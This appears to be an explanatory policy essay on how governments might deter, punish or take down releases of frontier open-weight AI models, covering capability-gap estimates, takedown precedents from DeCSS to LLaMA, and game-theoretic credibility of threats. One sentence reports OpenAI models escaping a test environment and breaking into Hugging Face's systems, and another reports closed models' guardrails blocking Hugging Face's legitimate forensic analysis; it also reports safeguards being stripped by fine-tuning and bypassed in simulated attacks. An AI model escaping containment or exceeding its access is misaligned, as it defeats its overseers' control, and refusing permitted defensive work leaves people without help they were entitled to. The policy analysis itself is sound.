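# Coercive enforcement against states and firms that release frontier AI weights

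## What would it mean to punish the release of a frontier model?

Coercive enforcement against the release of frontier AI weights is governments' use of threats and penalties to stop firms, states or individuals from publishing the most capable AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and frontier weights are those of models at or near the highest capability of their time. The measures discussed range from exclusion from a national market to military strikes. A developer can publish weights in minutes and nobody can recall them, so a threat is useful only if the developer believes it before publishing.

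### Weights, hosted services and distillation

A developer trains a model by running a very large computation that adjusts its weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, which the developer can make available in two ways. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the file on its servers and customers send requests over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). The developer can monitor use, ban customers, fix faults or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, usually on a repository such as Hugging Face. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the regulatory problem is that other people can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) without depending on a provider.

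Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for control because they are enough to run and alter the model.

Some developers offer a model through an API first and release its weights later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That gave other governments up to twelve days in which anyone could test the model but only Moonshot had the weights.

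Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model, and it is a separate act from release. It requires access to the other model's answers, not to its weights. A firm can distil a rival's model and keep the result private, or release a model made without distillation. American officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. That complaint concerns how the developers made their models, and it would apply even if they had never released them.

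### Who publishes, and how far behind the frontier

The strongest open weights come from three Chinese firms: Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which makes GLM, and DeepSeek. In the United States, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, OpenAI and Google have released smaller open models, and Meta announced plans in the summer to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. To stop such releases, the US government would have to deal with American companies as well as foreign ones.

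*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open model on an index that combines many tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so published estimates differ partly because they measure it on different dates.

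Two other groups have measured cyber capability, the most immediate worry. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and in simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the narrow tasks, but in the simulated networks it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used an index from the research group Epoch AI and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

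Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag in general capability. Its page *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of test affects the estimated gap at least as much as the choice of field. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from the WeirdML benchmark team, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The private figure may be somewhat too high, since testers often run Chinese models through third-party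 hosts whose faulty set-ups can lower scores. All these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models match, so a policymaker who wants to know when open models will match today's best closed models can only extrapolate. The estimates also exclude models that laboratories keep to themselves.

The 2026 figures suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months on most measures, and by more on private tests. A government considering enforcement can therefore see from closed models which capabilities are coming, and has a few months to decide whether to stop anyone from releasing weights that have them.

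### Why some people want to prevent release

The main argument is that users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers of hosted models add filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filters out. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but users can reverse this with further fine-tuning. Nor can developers monitor what users do with their copies. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

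This argument now applies to a particular model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so their emphasis deserves some caution, but others have also found the capability. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

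If nine laboratories judge a capability too dangerous to publish and a tenth publishes it, the public has the capability anyway. No shared standard exists to prevent this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan et al.) describes how OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 and deliberately trained it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Voluntary restraint gives little protection under these conditions, which is why some people move from proposing standards to proposing penalties.

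Few of them want to ban open weights altogether. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban "a terrible idea" and argues for outlawing only models, open or closed, that fail a safety assessment. Even this narrower ban would need a means of enforcement against a developer who publishes anyway.

### Why others oppose restriction

Opponents point first to the benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine and modify a model directly, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier system. Businesses can adapt a model to their own purposes and keep their data in-house. Open models are also cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with a closed Claude model, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

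Defenders against cyberattacks also use open-weight models. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. How far this generalises is open to dispute. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an objection from one critic, Papadatos, that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

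Gomes defends open weights on the grounds of independence. The United States holds roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models) and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, so their practical alternative to open weights is a hosted service under foreign control. He expects restriction to push users towards informal channels and offshore providers where nobody can see what they do. He adds that fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. However, such a provider can screen its customers or switch the service off, unlike a developer that has released its weights.

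The size of the danger is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a run of critical software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted to being nervous about it. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. The evidence so far fits a costly period of repair better than a catastrophe, though a few months of experience with one model cannot show what a more capable one would do.

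### The vocabulary of coercion

Deterrence uses threats to persuade someone not to act, while compellence uses them to persuade someone to act or to stop acting. "Do not publish these weights" is a deterrent demand, and "take your model off the market" is a compellent one. The distinction is less clear once a laboratory has announced a release date, because it must then publicly reverse itself to comply.

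A second distinction is between punishment and denial. Punishment imposes a penalty for an act, as when a government freezes a developer's bank accounts after a release, while denial makes the act impossible or useless, as when the developer never obtains the chips to train the model. The same measure can do both, as when an export ban on chips punishes a firm for its last model and prevents it from training the next.

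An enforcer announces a penalty before the weights are published (ex ante) and carries it out afterward (ex post), when it can no longer affect that model. The penalty can then only hinder the developer's future work and influence anyone considering a later release.

The instruments that governments have used or that analysts have proposed run, from mildest to most severe, roughly as follows:

1. Exclusion from markets bars a developer's models or services from a country's customers, public agencies or app stores.
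2. Loss of chips and cloud computing cuts the developer off from the hardware it needs, for instance through the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports of controlled items need a licence.
3. Financial sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid banks and companies to deal with it.
4. Prosecution exposes executives, employees or other individuals to fines and prison.
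5. Sabotage damages a project covertly, by cyberattack or other means, as in the proposed deterrence regime known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
6. Military strikes destroy data centres or other facilities.

The order is approximate. A large company may survive a fine that would ruin an individual, and a firm that depends on exports may fear losing a market more than having its accounts frozen.

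### What governments have penalised so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have punished anyone simply for publishing frontier weights, though some have acted against related conduct. The United States has prosecuted chip smugglers, including a network that, according to Gomes, moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Restrictions on Chinese AI services have mostly rested on concerns about data security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", though the stated offence was distillation.

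Official policy on release itself has been more lenient than the threats suggest. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for frontier models apparently excludes open-weight models, after the chipmaker Nvidia and others campaigned in their defence. China may be the first to regulate publication itself. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on new open-weight models.

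### Three different targets

A private firm is the most familiar target. It has customers, suppliers and bank accounts, and it usually releases weights for commercial reasons. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, has said that openness helps the company win acceptance overseas. Losing foreign markets would take away that benefit, which would hurt the firm if it values those markets more than its standing at home.

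A state that backs the firm can replace its lost revenue, supply it with chips or order a release that the firm would rather avoid. China's government has promoted AI as a global public good, so a foreign demand to stop publishing would challenge a declared policy as well as a company. But a state can also forbid releases that its firms want to make, which makes it a possible partner in enforcement. Threats against a state also risk retaliation, and that risk rises steeply towards the end of the list.

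An individual can hardly train a frontier model but can leak one, or remove the safeguards from a published model and upload the result. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, according to Özcan and colleagues. Trade measures have little effect on someone with no exports or data centre, but prison is a serious threat if the authorities can identify the person and their country of residence is willing to prosecute or extradite.

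## Can weights be taken back once they are published?

A government that fails to stop a release can still order companies to take the weights down. The order would remove only some copies, and how many would depend on how far the file had spread. Film studios, record companies and one AI developer have tried to suppress published code since 1999, and their attempts offer evidence of how well takedowns work. Weights are much larger than most of that code, however, which could in principle make them easier to contain.

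### How a release spreads

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows the usual sequence. The company announced the model in the middle of the month and promised the weights by 27 July. On 22 July vLLM (2026), a project whose free software many companies use to run open models, announced that it was working with Moonshot and the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to finish the integration, so that hosts could offer the model from the first day. With less than two days left, 230 people were waiting on Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026).

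An American order could have reached Hugging Face, Nvidia and AMD in that week, before the public could download the weights. Moonshot could still have uploaded the file to a Chinese repository, so the order would have made the release less convenient without preventing it. *Policy Approaches*, by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considers four restrictions that would apply at this early stage: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, government review before release, and a staged release that widens access in steps. NTIA concedes that the risks will persist if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them too.

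Once weights are uploaded, how fast they can be copied depends on the downloader's connection. K3's weights come to 1.56 terabytes in 96 files. At full speed, downloading them takes about 20 minutes for a data centre with a 10-gigabit line, three and a half hours for an office with one gigabit, and a day and a half for a home with 100 megabits. If Hugging Face removed the page an hour after release, most home users would miss the file but well-connected hosts would already have it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) confirmed support for Nvidia and AMD chips on release day. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers selling access that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the hosting company Umans describes serving the model on release day from the public download, with no advance briefing and no deal with Moonshot.

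According to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025), an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) was downloaded more than 400,000 times in a month. Some of those downloads were surely partial or repeated, since a company may fetch the same files each time it sets up a server. But if only one in a hundred gave a new owner a complete copy, 4,000 copies existed by the end of the month.

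Anyone with a complete copy can upload it elsewhere or share it through a peer-to-peer system such as BitTorrent. BitTorrent breaks a file into pieces that users send to one another, so each person who downloads also becomes a supplier and there is no central server to shut down. An order can remove websites that list the download link, but the link is short enough to paste into a message, and sharing continues as long as enough users stay online to supply all the pieces.

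Users also alter the file. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The uploader hudabey (2026) converted K3 to a new 4-bit format, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, on 29 July, two days after release. DevQuasar's *moonshotai.Kimi-K3-GGUF* uses around two bits per number, and vcruz305's *Kimi-K3 UD-IQ1_S GGUF* uses roughly one. One uploader can produce many such files. Unsloth AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking-GGUF*, for example, holds 16.9 terabytes of versions of one earlier model. A host that blocks only exact copies of the original will miss all of these. Fine-tuned models are harder still to block, because someone must decide how much a model has to change before an order against the original no longer covers it.

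### Does size make a release containable?

Size does little to prevent possession. K3 fits on a single two-terabyte drive that a traveller can carry across a border.

Running the model is much harder, because the chips need enough memory to hold all the weights, plus some working space. A user who worked through the requirements on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page put the minimum at eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Eight AMD MI355X chips or sixteen Nvidia B200s would also be enough. Nvidia publishes a set-up that uses 32 of its older H200 chips. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s as enough for that model, which has one trillion parameters compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

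Few individuals own such machines, but they can rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, which a small business or a criminal gang could afford.

Size also discourages volunteers from keeping public copies, since someone has to store and transmit terabytes. The Hugging Face user John1604 announced the deletion of a compressed version of Kimi K2 Thinking because it took up nearly a terabyte of a limited storage allowance and had too few downloads. The 4-bit version of K3 had only 174 downloads in a month. At that point, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, could not run K3. Even at two bits per number, K3's 2.8 trillion numbers take up about 700 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

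Most people who want to use a very large model therefore depend on companies that sell access to it or rent out the chips, and a government can give orders to the companies within its jurisdiction. Sellers of access would be easier to police, because a cloud company that rents out whole machines does not normally see which model a customer runs and would have to start checking.

This advantage is temporary because chips gain memory, developers fit the same ability into smaller models, and anyone who can run K3 can distil it into a smaller model without Moonshot's permission. The advantage would not exist for a dangerous model that was already small when it was released.

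### DeCSS

The first long fight over published code concerned DVDs. Studios scrambled their films with a system called CSS and gave player manufacturers the keys on condition that they kept them secret. On 6 October 1999 someone posted DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled the films. *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (Premo, 2004), a California Court of Appeal opinion, describes the industry's response. The industry's lawyers learned of the program on 25 October and sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers during November. About 25 of the 66 sites came down. By 28 December the industry had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 countries, and about 93 of them were still up. Many operators had refused to comply, according to the California Supreme Court's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003).

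The licensing body for CSS sued in California under trade-secret law, naming every site operator it could identify. Programmers responded by spreading the code as widely as they could before the hearing, handing out diskettes at the courthouse, printing parts of the program on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to distribute it. In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS, reasoning that refusing the order would encourage thieves of trade secrets to publish them as fast and widely as possible.

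The appeals lasted four years. The Court of Appeal first struck the order down on free-speech grounds, but the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2003, assuming that trade-secret law supported the order. In 2004 the Court of Appeal found that trade-secret law did not support it. An order could not help "if there is no secret left to protect", Premo wrote, and too many people had copied DeCSS by the time of the lawsuit for it to still be a secret. He acknowledged the unwelcome implication that an anonymous or penniless person could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold liable.

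The studios did better in New York, where they sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. They relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans offering the public technology designed to get around copy protection. Corley obeyed a preliminary order to stop posting DeCSS, but linked to other sites that had it and urged more people to copy it. In August 2000 the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, banned him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and the appeal court upheld the ban in *Universal v Corley* (2001).

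Corley's side argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan answered that accepting this argument would reward defendants for spreading a program before a court could act. He compared Corley to a man who is about to burn a pasture and cannot use an approaching wildfire as an excuse. He also expected the decision to warn other publishers.

The two results differ because trade-secret law protects secrecy, which wide copying destroys, while Section 1201 forbids offering a program. A court can enforce that ban against one publisher even if many others still offer the program. A government that wanted to act against published weights would need a law like Section 1201. Even such a law would not remove the existing copies, just as DeCSS remained available from many other sites after the ban on Corley.

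### The 2007 AACS key

The film industry tried again with AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. In February 2007 a hobbyist published a key that could apparently decrypt every disc then on sale. The key was 16 bytes long, written as 32 digits and letters. K3's weights are about 100 billion times as long.

The consortium behind the system, AACS LA, began sending letters in April, again relying on section 1201. Blogs.Harvard's *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key* (2007) reproduces the one to Google, in which the consortium listed pages on four blogs and gave the company a week to confirm that it had removed them. It also told Google never to provide such a tool, or a link to one, in future. Hosts had a strong reason to obey, because the DMCA protects them from damages for users' copyright infringement if they remove material on request, but it was unclear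 whether that protection covered a claim under section 1201.

Most sites removed the key at first. On 1 May the news site Digg began deleting posts and closing accounts, and its users responded by posting the key faster than Digg could remove it. For a while links to the key filled the entire front page, according to *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, a blog post from CITP, a Princeton research centre. Digg gave in that night, and its founder published the key himself. Within a week the number of Google results for the key rose from 9,410 to more than 700,000, according to Stanford's computer science site (2006–07). Such counts are rough, but the key had been public for more than two months without much notice before the attempt to suppress it made it famous.

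The consortium's chairman, Michael Ayers, still promised legal and technical action. Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007) quotes an interview in which he admitted that tracing everyone who had published the key was a "resource intensive exercise". No prosecution appears to have followed.

Ayers had never expected to erase the key. *AACS Diggs a hole* (Healey, 2007) reports his two reasons for the letters: to limit copying until the industry could replace the compromised software, and to show that the industry would act. AACS, unlike CSS, allowed such repairs. Manufacturers had already updated the two video players that hackers had exploited, and new discs would disable the old versions. The repair did not last. On 17 May, a week before discs using the next key reached the shops, hackers reported extracting it.

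Published weights, like DeCSS, cannot be made useless by changing the locks. The closest equivalent is for software companies to fix the flaws that a published model could exploit. A takedown might give them a little more time to do so.

### youtube-dl

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, to remove youtube-dl, a free program for downloading online video. RIAA's main claim, again under section 1201, was that the program circumvented YouTube's copy protection. It also objected to a test file that referred to copyrighted songs. GitHub removed the project and several forks (copies that other developers make to modify a program), as TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software* reported.

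Hundreds of new copies of youtube-dl appeared within days of the takedown, many of them on GitHub itself. Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO* quotes a report that one copy was in GitHub's public archive of takedown notices, and that someone had encoded the program in a set of images. Hackaday (2020) concluded on 27 October that the takedown had "utterly failed to contain the spread of the program".

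RIAA's takedown request did more harm to youtube-dl's upkeep. The developers coordinated their work on GitHub, and WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* points out that the request would have left them without that platform. Upkeep matters because changes to YouTube can break old versions. By the end of October, one user had found that September's version no longer played a particular video and had switched to a fork that did.

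The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took up the developers' case. Its lawyer argued in *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020) that YouTube sends the same instructions to every browser and that youtube-dl merely follows them. DVD players, by contrast, needed secret keys that manufacturers held under licence. GitHub accepted the argument and restored the project on 16 November, about three weeks after removing it, once the maintainers had also replaced the references to songs. RIAA's claim also led GitHub, the most important host of open code, to adopt policies that made it harder to pressure. In *Standing up for developers* (2020), GitHub promised that technical and legal experts would examine every such claim and that it would leave a project up in doubtful cases. The company also pledged $1 million towards developers' legal defence.

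### Meta's notices over LLaMA

Meta's takedown notices in 2023 are the closest precedent because they concerned a model's weights. Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February, and the weights leaked within about a week. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed takedown requests.

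This time the legal basis was copyright. Under GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*, a copyright owner investigates and sends a notice with the legally required details, and GitHub acts without waiting for a court. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) complained that a project called llama-dl was hosting LLaMA or helping people to download it, and that most of the project's forks were doing the same. GitHub acted the next day against all 403 repositories in the network. No judge had to decide whether copyright covers weights. Some people dispute that it does, because weights are produced by an automated computation.

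The notices did not end LLaMA's availability. On 6 June, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the model's "unrestrained availability" (US Senate, 2023). LLaMA was easier to pass around than K3 because its files were smaller. At two bytes per weight, its smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes, and all four versions together take up about 240.

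Smaller publishers may comply more readily with demands to remove weights. The Heretic project removed its modified Llama models from its repositories after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to an undated Techyon report.

### What a takedown can achieve

An order against published weights could aim to erase the copies, make casual access harder, or keep large commercial hosts from offering the model. The four disputes show that whether such an order can work depends on the aim.

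Attempts to erase DeCSS and the AACS key both failed. The industry's letters left about four-fifths of the known DeCSS pages up, and pressure on Digg led to many more copies of the key. Fewer people would keep a frontier model because of its size, but one surviving copy is enough to make more. An order could prevent this only if it took effect before anyone finished downloading the weights, which means within about 20 minutes for a well-connected host.

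Takedowns have a mixed effect on casual access. They work poorly when the material is tiny and the attempt attracts publicity, as the AACS consortium discovered. A takedown of K3 would attract plenty of publicity, but the model is too large to spread as easily. Its casual users also rely on hosted services, most of which charged $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output on release day, according to Willison. If those services closed, a casual user would have to rent chips at around $64 an hour and set up the model. That would put off many people, including some who meant harm but lacked money or skill, though others would turn to a host abroad.

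Legal demands have worked best against large hosts and publishers, which have known addresses and assets to lose. GitHub removed 403 repositories a day after Meta's complaint, and even Corley stopped posting DeCSS when a court ordered him to. But they comply only while the legal claim looks sound and their users tolerate it, as the reversals at Digg and GitHub show. A host in an unfriendly country may never comply.

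Governments would also lack the legal basis used in these cases, where every complainant was a private party asserting its own rights. A developer that chooses to publish weights has given everyone permission to copy them, so it has no complaint to make. A government would have to create its own legal basis. It could pass a law against distribution, which in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge, or impose sanctions like those the US Treasury imposed on the cryptocurrency program Tornado Cash.

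A government might also limit the use of published weights by putting pressure on the developer. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A government with enough influence over Moonshot could press it to refuse those agreements. This would keep law-abiding large hosts away but would not stop anyone who ignored the licence.

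### What cannot be undone

Once determined actors have the weights, nobody can take them back. A foreign intelligence service, a well-funded criminal group or a competent company can download a model on the first day, store it offline and run it for as long as it has the chips. The weights do not expire, and unlike youtube-dl, they do not need updates to keep working when a website changes.

Users can even give a model abilities it lacked on release. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024. By early 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples that users could use to cheaply train a model of that kind to reason at length before answering. A government that judges a model by what it can do on release day may therefore underestimate the effect of failing to stop the release.

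A government can more easily make published weights less convenient to use than take them back. It can press hosts within its reach to stop selling access, and it can forbid chipmakers to help adapt their products to a model. Such help can affect how fast a model runs. In vLLM's tests, an add-on model that drafts text for K3 to check raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second for each user, according to the summary on Moonshot AI's page. But both vLLM and the add-on are open to everyone, so an order could more easily slow this work than stop it.

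After a developer has published one model's weights, export controls, sanctions or a deal with the developer could still affect whether it publishes the next set. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, so anyone limited to a stored copy of K3 would have begun to fall behind.

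## When is a threat to punish a release credible?

A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to guess whether the enforcer will punish it afterwards, when punishment can no longer stop anyone from copying the file. A simple model shows how confident the developer must be of punishment to be deterred, and why the enforcer may struggle to convince it.

### The releaser's choice

Suppose the releaser gains *b* from publishing, whether in foreign customers, prestige or anything else it values. Let *p* be the chance of attribution, meaning that the enforcer establishes who released the weights. Let *q* be the chance that the enforcer then carries out its threat, and *c* the added cost to the releaser if it does. The threat deters the releaser only if

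*p* × *q* × *c* > *b*

Suppose a company gains *b* = $10 million by releasing weights and loses *c* = $30 million if it is punished. If it publishes under its own name, attribution is certain (*p* = 1), so the probability of punishment, *q*, must exceed one third to deter it. The company holds back if it sees a 40% chance of punishment, because it expects to lose $12 million, but publishes at 30%, when it expects to lose $9 million. If the weights instead leak anonymously and *p* falls to 0.3, the expected loss is only $9 million even if punishment is certain once the company is identified, so the threat does not deter the release.

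A larger penalty can deter a release at a lower *q*. With *c* = 60, *q* needs to be only one sixth. But larger penalties usually hurt the enforcer more too, which makes them harder to believe. If doubling the penalty cuts *q* from 40% to 15%, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 9, which is too low to deter the release. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, held that a threat is too large only when its size makes people doubt it, as with a threat of prison for overtime parking.

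The model leaves out attitudes to risk, which could lead a cautious company to hold back at a lower *q* or a reckless one to publish at a higher *q*. All the quantities are the releaser's own estimates, so even a government that fully intends to punish will not deter a developer that thinks the threat is a bluff.

### Why the enforcer may not follow through

Punishing a release also imposes a loss on the enforcer, *k*. Sanctions reduce trade and invite retaliation, and a prosecution takes years of officials' time. Punishment cannot bring back weights that are already public, and the enforcer's remaining reason to punish is the effect on future releasers. So it punishes only if the reputation it gains with them, *r*, exceeds *k*. The developer's estimate of *q* is therefore an estimate of how likely *r* is to exceed *k*.

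Economists call this problem time-inconsistency, because the plan that looks best beforehand is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Before a release, the government wants everyone to believe that it will punish, but afterwards it would rather not. Schelling described such threats as ones the threatener has "no incentive to carry out either before the event or after".

He also wrote that when such a threat fails, both sides want to undo the commitment and look for an excuse to do so. A government that had promised to punish the release of any frontier model might decide that the released model was not quite at the frontier. A developer that expects such an excuse will discount the threat from the start.

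According to Schelling, the target's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat. A developer can publish before a government has settled its policy. A developer that isn't ready to publish can commit itself to doing so, for instance by promising customers a release date, as Moonshot did with both K3 and K3.1 Pro. Whatever Moonshot's motive, a public promise makes backing down embarrassing, which adds to *b* in the model.

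### The chain-store paradox

The claim that a government will punish the first releaser to deter the rest is harder to justify than it seems, as *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed.

A chain store has branches in ten towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives a simple version of this game, to which we add numbers. If the rival stays out, it earns nothing and the chain earns 2. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, the rival earns ½ and the chain earns nothing. If the chain instead starts a price war, the rival loses ½ and the chain loses 1.

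In the tenth town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will open. A price war in the ninth town would not change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The ninth rival can work this out and opens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens and the chain never fights, even though fighting early looks like common sense. Selten concluded that the limits of human reasoning explain real behaviour.

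If the government is the chain store and the laboratories are its rivals, *r* is zero at the last release and, by the same logic, at every earlier one.

### How reputation can work

Kreps and Wilson restored the common-sense answer by changing one assumption. In their version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars to sharing. Even a chain that dislikes price wars then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market would end the rivals' doubt.

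Even a very small suspicion that the chain likes to fight can keep early rivals out. With the numbers above, the last rival stays out only if it sees more than a 50% chance that the chain likes to fight. The threshold is 25% for the second-to-last rival, and it halves again for each earlier one. If all ten rivals start out seeing a 10% chance, the first seven stay out and the eighth is the first to enter.

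Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, a reputation is worth more the longer the series of challenges and the more the defender values the future. They also found that if a market is lucrative enough, a rival will enter even when it is certain of a price war. In the terms used here, *b* is then larger than *c*, so no reputation can deter the challenger.

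These results are somewhat encouraging for an enforcer. Leading laboratories publish new weights every few months, so a government that punishes one release could influence many later ones. But there are three difficulties.

A reputation for punishing is fragile. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store that shares a single market with a rival convinces every later rival that it is weak. Governments have let many open-weight releases go unpunished, but this is not quite the same as giving in, since they had not threatened to punish publication as such. An enforcer would still need to explain why the next release was different, perhaps by naming a capability that no earlier open model had.

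The challenger may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson found that when one rival can enter repeatedly and each side is unsure of the other, the two may fight a war of attrition, each taking losses in the hope that the other gives up first. A laboratory that expects to publish many more models, or a state that backs it, has a reason to absorb the first punishment. A releaser with only one model to publish has much less to gain from a fight.

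The series may also end. Suppose a government believes that one model would do most of the possible damage if its weights came out. Once they did, the government would have little left to deter, and *r* would fall sharply. Reputation therefore supports threats against a run of moderately dangerous releases better than it supports a threat against the single worst one.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that their conclusion depended heavily on the doubt they had assumed. They suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right doubt, and one cannot learn from game theory which doubt real people have.

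The historical evidence doesn't settle how large *r* is either. According to the University of Virginia, the political scientist Todd Sechser found that following through on threats "seems to carry few reputation benefits" and considerable drawbacks. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that a reputation for resolve affects how often a state gets into later disputes, but according to a critique in War on the Rocks, they measured whether the state had won or lost earlier disputes rather than its reputation for resolve. The closest evidence concerns American sanctions. In *Sending a Message*, Timothy Peterson studied whether targets look at how the United States treated others who resisted. According to a summary by PoliSciData, he found suggestive but weaker evidence that a target is more likely to give in if the United States has recently imposed sanctions on someone else. An enforcer would be unwise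 to assume that *r* is large.

### Ways to bind the enforcer

If reputation alone is too weak, a government can try to make backing down impossible or damaging to itself. Schelling calls this commitment and compares it to burning the bridge behind an army so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat.

A legislature can make a threat more credible by requiring sanctions against anyone who publishes the weights of a model above a stated level of capability, because the government would then have to break or change the law to avoid punishing them. The best evidence for this approach comes from nuclear policy. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that legislation by Congress in the late 1970s made American sanctions threats credible. Sanctions did not halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but they deterred other states from starting.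 This success is easy to miss because a state that never starts a programme never appears in a list of sanctions cases.

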